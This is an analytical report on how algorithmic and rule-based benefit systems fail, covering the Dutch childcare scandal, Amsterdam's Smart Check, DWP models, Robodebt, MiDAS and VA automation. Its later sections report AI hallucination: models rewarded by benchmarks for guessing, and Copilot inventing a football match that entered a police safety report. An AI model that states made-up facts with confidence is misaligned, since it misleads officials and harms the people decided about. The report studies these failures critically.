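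The best remedy is to investigate some claims at random. This takes staff time and puts honest people through an investigation that nothing about their claims prompted. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only about 100 frauds to learn from.

### Data cascades

Developers may not notice faults like these for years. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and cause harm later in a project. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries in mid-2020. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

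The most common cause, reported by 54.7% of practitioners, was that the physical world was messier than the training data. For instance, traffic cameras moved in the wind, and a drop of oil on a lens could look like cancer. In cases described by 43.4%, developers had to interpret data from a field they did not know well. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who received its predictions said the predictions were wrong. Most poaching attacks had never entered the data, much as undetected fraud never enters an agency's files. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Practitioners mostly watched overall measures such as accuracy, which gave them little idea whether the data were at fault.

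The 92% is the share of interviewees who recalled a problem, so it is weak evidence of how many AI projects had one. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and could not watch them work because of the pandemic. Seven interviewees worked in credit and finance, and the paper lists nobody working on welfare. The study is also more than six years old. Its lasting value is in the practitioners' explanations, especially their account that employers and journals rewarded them for better models and hardly at all for better data.

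### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority began using a predictive model in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand, but nobody told them why a particular family's application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found this discriminatory in 2020 and later fined the authority.

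"Incorrect" is a poor proxy for fraud because a parent can make an application incorrect by leaving out a signature. Without an explanation of the score, an official could not easily tell whether it reflected a sign of dishonesty or just a family's difficulty with forms.

The model was only one part of the scandal in which the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment. The authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and many families came under suspicion without the model, through investigations of childcare agencies. Amnesty's evidence comes from official documents, not a test of the model, so it shows how the scores could mislead but not how often they did.

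### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam's city government knew about the scandal when it designed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes the project, to which the city gave journalists unusual access. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, including applicants' assets and previous benefit claims, and excluded nationality, gender and age. Its training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the labels covered only people who had been selected for investigation.

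In the city's tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although it had no data on nationality. The developers reweighted the training data so that files of people with a non-Western background whom the city had judged worth investigating counted for less. In tests on old cases, this largely removed the difference.

The city then tried Smart Check on new applications in 2023, and bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now wrongly flagged more often. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city ended the project.

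The pilot was short, so chance may explain part of the reversal. New applicants may also have differed from the people in the old files. A more basic limit is that reweighting can make two groups' labels count equally, but it can't identify which labels are wrong or supply outcomes for people nobody investigated. Amsterdam's best decision was probably to run a pilot and measure the results before relying on the model, because tests on old data hadn't shown the reversal.

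### The model for Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first regular payment. Since 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions has used a predictive model to score these requests, and it pauses payment on those with high scores until a caseworker has reviewed them. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's official transparency record, confirms that the model learned from the outcomes of past advances but withholds all details of the training data, on the grounds that they could help fraudsters.

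DWP has taken sensible precautions against selective labels. It sends caseworkers a random sample of the requests that the model rated low risk, mixed in with high-risk ones. The caseworkers don't see the score or know whether the model referred the request. This lets DWP learn about frauds the model missed, and gives caseworkers less reason to refuse someone just because the model rated their request high risk.

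The fairness analysis in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with a reference group, whose figure is 1. It labels a referral correct if the caseworker refused the advance. This label is weak because caseworkers can be wrong, and the analysis therefore measures how often they agreed with the model.

| Group | Reference group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral is "correct" |
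|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were correct only slightly more than half as often. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is striking but matters less because that group made up only 0.1% of the data.

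DWP's reading of some other rows is less convincing. It considers a result good when both numbers are on the same side of 1, so it was satisfied with the result for couples. But referrals of couples' requests were only about a quarter as likely to be right as referrals of single people's requests, so couples who were referred had more reason to complain than this test suggests.

The row for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. DWP accepts that it needs attention, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) concludes that the model refers too many non-UK nationals. Yet their referrals were about as likely to end in refusal as those of UK nationals. At face value, this suggests that fraud was more common among requests made in the names of non-UK nationals, which is possible because fraudsters lie about who they are. But genuine non-UK applicants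 could also have found it harder to produce documents that satisfied a caseworker, which would lead to the same numbers. DWP would need experts to recheck a sample of the refusals to tell these explanations apart.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, decided to take no further action over the model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it confidential evidence that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the crude method the Dutch authority used, but it does not explain why non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred. Other characteristics can be associated with nationality, as Amsterdam discovered.

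### How well the advances model finds fraud

DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, but this is hard to evaluate. DWP describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were requests the model had rated high-risk, and DWP made no further adjustment, the model could be at most twice as effective as the sample. DWP must have weighted the results or meant something else by the phrase.

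The ratio also does not measure the model's precision. If caseworkers refused 2% of requests in a random sample, they would refuse about 6% of those the model flagged, and if they refused 20%, they would refuse 58%. A model with 58% precision would be far easier to justify than one with 6%, but DWP has withheld the number of referrals, which is needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

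The savings so far are small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests for advances that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP does not know what the model cost, and its head told MPs that other controls had prevented much more fraud. Most genuine applicants also seem to have been only modestly affected. They had to find extra evidence, but their median delay was one day. DWP has promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

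### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

DWP also reviews existing Universal Credit claims, and in November 2026 it was testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP says staff will make all the decisions. The reviews are a much larger operation than the checks on advances. Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, asking claimants for evidence and interviewing them. Until now, DWP has selected some claims at random and the rest using simple rules written by people.

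In 2024–25, reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they examined, while DWP's annual fraud statistics, which use a random sample, showed errors in 24%. DWP told the National Audit Office that the statistics count any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. A model trained on labels that use one definition and judged by the other could seem no better than choosing claims at random, even if it was good at finding large errors.

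Tech Monitor reports that DWP told MPs its AI for case reviews would use details from historical cases, and admitted that the AI was biased but still at an early stage. Past reviews mostly cover claims that the existing rules picked out, so a model trained on them would learn little about errors those rules miss. DWP could instead train the model on its randomly selected reviews and the sample behind its annual statistics, or at least test it on them, as long as it first decided which errors count.

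Outsiders have struggled to find out how the models perform. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were for different groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. This is consistent with using AI to choose claims for review, because a review need not be a fraud investigation. The distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to produce bank statements. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses showing differences between groups, including by age, in the pilot model for advances and in other pilot models (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*).

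### Thin and noisy credit records

Lenders face a related problem, but the noise is mostly in their information about applicants and less in the labels. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) studied credit scores and mortgage lending in the United States. They found that the scores predicted default about 5% less accurately for minority borrowers and about 10% less accurately for the fifth of people with the lowest incomes.

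Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the gap arose because the scoring formula suited white or richer borrowers better. Fitting a separate formula to the other groups did little to close the gap. The main cause was the credit records themselves. People who have borrowed little have "thin" files with few accounts, so lenders have less information to tell reliable borrowers from risky ones. A single missed payment has a large effect on such a file.

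Noise of this kind does harm even when it leaves the average score unchanged. A lender that can't distinguish between applicants has to treat them as close to the average for people with similar files. If that average is too risky, the lender turns away reliable borrowers along with the others. Blattner and Nelson used a statistical model of the mortgage market to estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gap in approval rates between disadvantaged groups and others. This estimate is less certain than the finding that the scores are noisier, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how lenders would respond.

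Better software cannot recover information that the file does not contain. Adding rent and utility payments could fill some of the gaps, but it would also put more missed payments on file. Lenders have selective labels too, because a bank does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a few random applicants just below its cut-off and see whether they repaid, much as DWP checks some low-risk advances. The bank would bear the extra losses, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay.

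## Rules that misstate the law and repeat the mistake

Mistakes in a rule-based system come from the people who turn a statute into conditions that a computer can apply, not from mislabelled files, because the system does not learn from past cases. Usually, legislators pass the statute, an agency expands it into regulations and a manual, the agency's policy staff condense the manual into "business rules", and programmers write those rules as code. A programmer who follows the business rules exactly also copies any mistake in them.

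A hypothetical law refuses unemployment benefit to anyone who left a job "without good cause". The agency might omit the exception for good cause, so that its software refuses everyone who ticks "I resigned". It might add a shortcut that isn't in the law and treat anyone who got no redundancy pay as having resigned. It might also choose a bad default, such as refusing everyone who picks "other" instead of one of the four good causes listed on the form. A man who resigned because a colleague attacked him would then lose his benefit, although any official who read his explanation would see that he had good cause.

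The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes an Arkansas algorithm that set how much home care disabled people received. It reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". Presumably the designers had counted foot problems as a sign of need and not thought about patients with a missing foot. According to the law review article *The Automated Administrative State*, programmers mostly put wrong rules into American benefit systems by mistake or through inattention.

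A defective rule gives the same wrong answer in every case it covers until someone changes it. Running the software again does not help, and neither does asking a second official to check the case against the same manual. But the consistency also makes the error fairly easy to find. If a rule gives the wrong answer in 1% of claims, a random sample of 300 claims will very probably include at least one of them:

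chance of at least one wrong decision in the sample = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

Once staff understand one wrong decision, they can search the files for other cases with the same facts. But they have to compare sampled decisions with the law, not just with the business rules.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare, and the government launched it in 2015. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on yearly income from tax records. The department divided that income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one.

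To see what this does, assume that claimants can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls (the "free area") and then lose 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar (the "taper"). A shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then loses her job, earns nothing in the second half, and claims benefit only for those 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she has no earnings. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so:

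apparent overpayment per fortnight = 0.50 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175

false debt = 13 × A$175 = A$2,275

The shop worker owes nothing. Two other people could have the same yearly income and also claim benefit only in the second half of the year, but conceal earnings while claiming. The table compares the three, assuming the full benefit is more than A$425 a fortnight.

| Earnings per fortnight, first half | Earnings per fortnight, second half | True debt | Debt from averaging |
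|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 | 0 | 0 | A$2,275 |
| A$500 | A$500 | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |
| 0 | A$1,000 | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |

Averaging gives the right result only for the person with steady earnings. It charges the honest shop worker for money she never received and charges the person who hid a full-time wage less than half of what they owe. It is especially inaccurate for unemployment benefits because people claim them when their income has just stopped.

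Payslips would have distinguished the three people at once, but claimants could not always produce them. The scheme covered financial years as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 about that year would have needed payslips more than five years old. The department also explained its figures poorly. The Australian chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme where case officers explained discrepancies in yearly income and let people correct wrong information immediately.

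According to the same chapter, earlier automation had served Australian welfare fairly well, saving work and guarding against the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff. So Robodebt is much better evidence against adopting an unlawful rule than against using computers to calculate benefits.

### The inquiries and the compensation

The public was heavily criticising Robodebt by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement welcoming the inquiry's findings, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. The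 higher figure probably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

The Robodebt Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concludes that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Witnesses described officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

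Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, and the NACC (2026) published its report on them in March. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one of the two intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015. The other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The NACC did not refer either person for prosecution because some key evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court. These findings help explain why such a simple mistake lasted for years. The cabinet committee and the ombudsman could both have questioned the averaging, but in each case an official misled people that scrutiny depended on.

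The government settled the first class action in 2020. The New Daily valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, while later reports give A$112 million, a figure that probably leaves out refunds and cancelled debts. Victims went back to court after the inquiry uncovered new information. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement, worth A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each.

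SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly recovered. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September the government was preparing a law to keep the payouts from being taxed or counted as income when victims claim benefits.

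### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had automated a similar mistake two years before Robodebt. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish fraud. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and the software averaged them over the quarter's 13 weeks. If somebody earned $650 a week for four weeks and was then laid off, their $2,600 in wages would average $200 a week, so they would appear to have hidden earnings in the nine weeks when they had none.

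Other rules made this worse. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), when MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because the software searched back over six years, many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. If they did not answer, or answered "yes" to one of the questions, the software recorded fraud without considering whether they had meant to deceive anyone. The agency then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefit, and seized tax refunds and wages to collect it. The agency had laid off nearly all its fraud investigators when it introduced the system.

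MiDAS is best known for a 93% error rate, a figure that comes from a partial review in 2016. The software had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided the reviewed cases alone, so the figure does not apply to cases in which staff took part. Michigan Public, in *State review* (2016), and other news outlets spread the figure. A federal appeals court later attributed the review to the state's auditor general, but the agency's spokesman told FOX 17 (2016) that the agency had done it with the US Department of Labor.

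The agency finished a full review in August 2017. The results cover everyone who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The bottom row combines the two rates above it.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
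| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 85% figure is a better measure of how MiDAS performed without staff, because it covers almost twice as many cases. If all the cases from the first review are among the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest.

A reversal does not necessarily mean that the agency owed the person money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because the system never considered intent. Some reversals also reflect missing evidence, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

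The investigators' 44% reversal rate may seem high for cases in which a person took part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) helps explain it. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. Investigators who used averaged wages would reach the same false finding as the software, however carefully they worked. Investigators' findings were reversed less often than those the computer made alone, but the cases referred to investigators may have been different to begin with.

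The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. Gilman reports that a class action over the false accusations took more than ten years and ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024.

### Survivors' benefits that software grants alone

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) makes monthly payments to the families of veterans who die from an injury or illness connected with their service. Since 2020, software has handled many claims for these payments from start to finish. It extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, applies rules written by the department's pension staff, grants the benefit and produces the letter. It passes any claim it cannot grant to staff, so it can wrongly grant a claim but cannot wrongly refuse one.

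The department's inspector general examined 160 grants that the software made between September 2023 and August 2024. Half of the 160 involved high blood pressure. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) uses this sample to estimate how many of about 8,100 grants had each fault.

| Fault | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
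|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

The inspectors preferred cautious figures, so they reported at least 8,000 grants with some legal or procedural fault and at least 2% with a wrong payment. Their central estimate for wrong payments is about 5%, but it is very uncertain because the sample contained only nine such cases. They estimated that $2.7 million or more was wrongly paid or withheld.

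The public radio station WFDD seriously misread the audit in its headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*. All 8,100 families in the review were granted the benefit, and the inspectors found that the evidence supported most of those grants. The 98% figure refers mainly to defective paperwork, including summary sheets that claimants don't normally need to see. WFDD also described the $2.7 million as overpayments, although it includes underpayments. The most serious errors were much rarer. In one case, the software granted the benefit because the veteran had service-related high blood pressure, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

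Still, some of the paperwork matters to families. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, so a widow could not tell whether the department had considered her other documents. A finding in her favour, such as that her husband's death was connected with his service, binds officials who later handle the claim unless they can show a clear error, but she may not know to rely on it if the letter leaves it out. The department disputes part of this criticism, arguing that its decisions comply with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings.

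The complaint that the software's explanations were too short is weaker. Pension staff told the inspectors that people who processed claims by hand often wrote short explanations too, and the department dropped the requirement for long ones in March 2025. The inspectors did not sample decisions by staff, so their figures cannot show whether the software was worse than the people it replaced.

### Why the shorter checklist mattered

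The department used a shorter quality checklist for automated decisions than for those made by staff. Its reviewers checked whether the software had misread data, failed to follow automation rules, or made grants it should not have made. They did not check whether the letter contained what the law requires, so a decision with the right outcome and a defective letter would pass.

The department defended using a different checklist for automated decisions by saying that the staff checklist is designed to catch variation between people, which software does not have. That is a good reason to check fewer automated cases, but not to check less in each one. Carefully comparing one decision with the legal requirements could have exposed a fault that the software repeated thousands of times.

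In April 2020 an analyst at the department reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. Pension staff reasoned that the letter would mention the application, and closed the report that month without changing anything. The inspectors checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

The department has agreed to revise the checklist. It planned to correct the letters and summary sheets by the end of October 2026 as part of a move to new software. A dispute about end-to-end automation remains. A 2022 law required the department to explain to Congress how its plans would reflect certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department did not disclose in its plan that software was already granting some claims without human involvement. Its lawyers regard the principles as aspirational and believe the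 law does not prevent such grants.

### Failures that recur in court

Robodebt and MiDAS are notorious partly because they were so bad, so they could give a distorted picture of how rules fail. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examines a broader sample of 71 US federal and state court dockets. In each, people had challenged algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment or food benefits. She finds that software departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or the system's limits distorted the translation of legal requirements into code.

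Between them, the systems in this section had all three problems. Gilman explains that MiDAS worked partly from data that the agency had converted incorrectly from its previous computer system. MiDAS also treated silence as an admission of fraud, a design choice that would have been easy to avoid. The VA software is a milder example of a system's limits, because it cannot detect when an unusual claim needs a fuller explanation. Better records and better rules could fix the first two problems, but for the third an agency would probably have to send some claims to a person.

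Gules-Guctas argues that such errors are neither isolated nor purely technical, and that agencies need legal, organisational and technical oversight together. Robodebt supports this, because even a flawless program would have produced unlawful debts. But court cases can't show how common each failure is. People sue when they have lost something and can find a lawyer, so a rule that pays everybody slightly too much, or that wrongs people who never find out, is unlikely to reach court.

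Complicated rules seem especially risky to automate. A study of American unemployment insurance, *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, found that automation made simpler programmes more accurate but could increase errors in complex ones. Complex programmes have more exceptions for a programmer to miss and more unusual claimants whom the rules do not anticipate.

### Language models that translate policy into code

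Under an approach called Rules as Code, a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly. Some governments and researchers hope this will prevent errors in translating law into code. Lawyers, policy staff and programmers could compare the law, a plain-language version of its logic and the code before anyone uses them. Writing the plain-language version and the code by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can help.

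In the Policy2Code challenge in summer 2024, twelve teams from the United States and Canada tried to turn benefit policies into software. The organisers, the Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute, ran four experiments of their own on food and medical benefits in seven states. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes these experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

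The first experiment tested what the models knew about eligibility. Two people scored the answers from 1 to 5, though neither was an expert in the states' policies. When the researchers asked who was eligible for a programme, the answers averaged 4.5 for relevance but 2.0 for completeness. When they asked about one condition at a time, such as the income limit, completeness rose to 3.1. The answers were usually on topic but left out conditions. An incomplete answer in a conversation misinforms one person, but if a programmer turned it into code, the omission would affect every claimant to whom the missing condition applied.

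The other experiments asked models to summarise official documents, extract rules in computer-readable form, and write eligibility software. The models did better when the instructions were detailed and the policy was simple. The researchers concluded that language models could help produce code, but complex policies still required outside knowledge and repeated human review.

The scores are badly out of date because all three models are at least two years old and current ones are far better at programming. Newer models would make fewer coding mistakes but would still need the right documents, and American benefit policies are scattered across long PDFs on many websites. Some gaps in a policy also require a decision that belongs to the agency. If a statute uses the term "good cause" and the manual does not explain it, a language model asked for working code may pick a meaning. That meaning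 could then apply to every claimant without any official's approval.

Independently translating the rules into code a second time could expose many of these mistakes. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested an online tool that tells people whether they may qualify for benefits. They wrote their own code from the eligibility guidelines, ran households modelled on census data through both programs, and looked for cases where the answers differed. This revealed major errors in the tool and gave its developers example households they could use to reproduce them. Language models should make the second translation much less work, but two similar models may misread a policy in the same way.

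The document programmers work from matters even more. If two careful programmers had each coded Robodebt from instructions to average people's income, their programs would have agreed on the A$2,275 debt. The mistake would have shown up only if at least one of them had worked from the statute. Outsiders would find it hard to check American benefits software against the law in this way, because no government agency there publishes its eligibility software as open source, according to *AI-Powered Rules as Code*.

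## False statements from language models in official decisions

A language model asked about a football match that never took place may invent a date and a competition and describe the match as fluently as a real one, whereas a database with no record of the match would return nothing. In October 2025 an English police force included an invented match of this kind in a report on whether to bar an Israeli club's supporters from a game in Birmingham.

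### Why language models make things up

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. To write an answer, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds a likely one to the text and repeats the process. Models learn patterns very well this way. For example, match reports resemble each other, so a model easily learns to write a sentence with two clubs, a competition and a date. But it cannot work out from other match reports whether two particular clubs met on a particular day.

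Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put this argument into mathematical form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this basic training will, under fairly mild assumptions, get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if every statement in the training text is true, so correcting errors in that text would not solve the problem.

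Developers train models further after this stage, and could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and an honest admission is worth none. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that a guess is right, then:

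expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A model's expected score for answering is above zero only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. When t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is less than 75% sure scores better on average by declining.

OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

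A model can also make a false statement when the file contains the correct information. It may misread a table in a scanned document or overlook an exception in a footnote. Sometimes the surrounding software gives the model only the first few pages, and the model makes up the missing content.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Agencies can reduce guessing by using retrieval. The software first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the most relevant passages and instructs it to answer from them, with citations. The model no longer has to rely on its training data, which may be years old, and an official can check the answer against the cited page.

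Retrieval depends on the quality of the search. If a claimant asks about this year's savings limit and the search finds last year's guidance, the model will give a wrong answer with a genuine citation. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess. It can also cite a real document that does not support its claim, which is harder to spot than an invented document because the link works.

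Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools on about 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. This is an improvement, but far from the "hallucination-free" citations that some vendors had advertised.

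### How error rates differ by task

Models make the fewest false statements when they summarise a short document they are given. The software company Vectara has tested such summaries since 2023, when GPT-4 added unsupported material to about 3% of them. By early 2025 the rate for the best models was below 1%. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, which are more like a real case file. On these, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%, although the models had not become worse.

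Questions about current events are harder for language models. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. In the BBC's own grading, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a first round at the end of 2024 to 37% in a second round in 2025.

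Language models do worst when asked about obscure facts without documents to consult. In a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, the best result at the time. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the remaining questions, or about 41% of the total.

These tests predate the models that agencies can buy in late 2026, which are considerably more capable. The figures are a better guide to which tasks are risky than to how often a current model errs. An agency that wants to know its own error rate has to check a sample of its outputs against the files.

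### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council takes advice on such events from a safety advisory group, in which the police have great influence. On 16 October the group advised that no Maccabi supporters should attend.

While preparing its assessment, West Midlands Police looked for Maccabi's earlier matches in Britain. Staff usually consult a national football intelligence system, and a search there found nothing relevant, according to the force's evidence in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told the committee that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no record of any incidents. The empty result therefore suggested that the earlier visits had passed without incident.

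Someone at the force kept looking and asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. Copilot described a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 in a real European competition, but the two clubs had not played each other. The false match then went into a written report for the safety advisory group's meeting on 24 October. The group's chair had promised that this meeting would consider the question afresh.

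Several people could have caught the mistake. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the home secretary. Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. In Hansard's *Home Affairs Committee* (2026), Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, suggested a simpler check, which was to phone the Metropolitan Police and ask how the West Ham match had gone.

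### Whether the AI error caused the ban

The safety advisory group received the claim about the invented match eight days after advising the ban. The claim was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report. Most of the others concerned Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
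| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had run several sources together and presented the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
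| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

AI may have accounted for more than one of the eight errors. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which draws on confidential evidence, concludes that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. A police commander included some of the AI-derived material in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. Copilot could therefore have influenced the decision, though not through the West Ham match in the later report.

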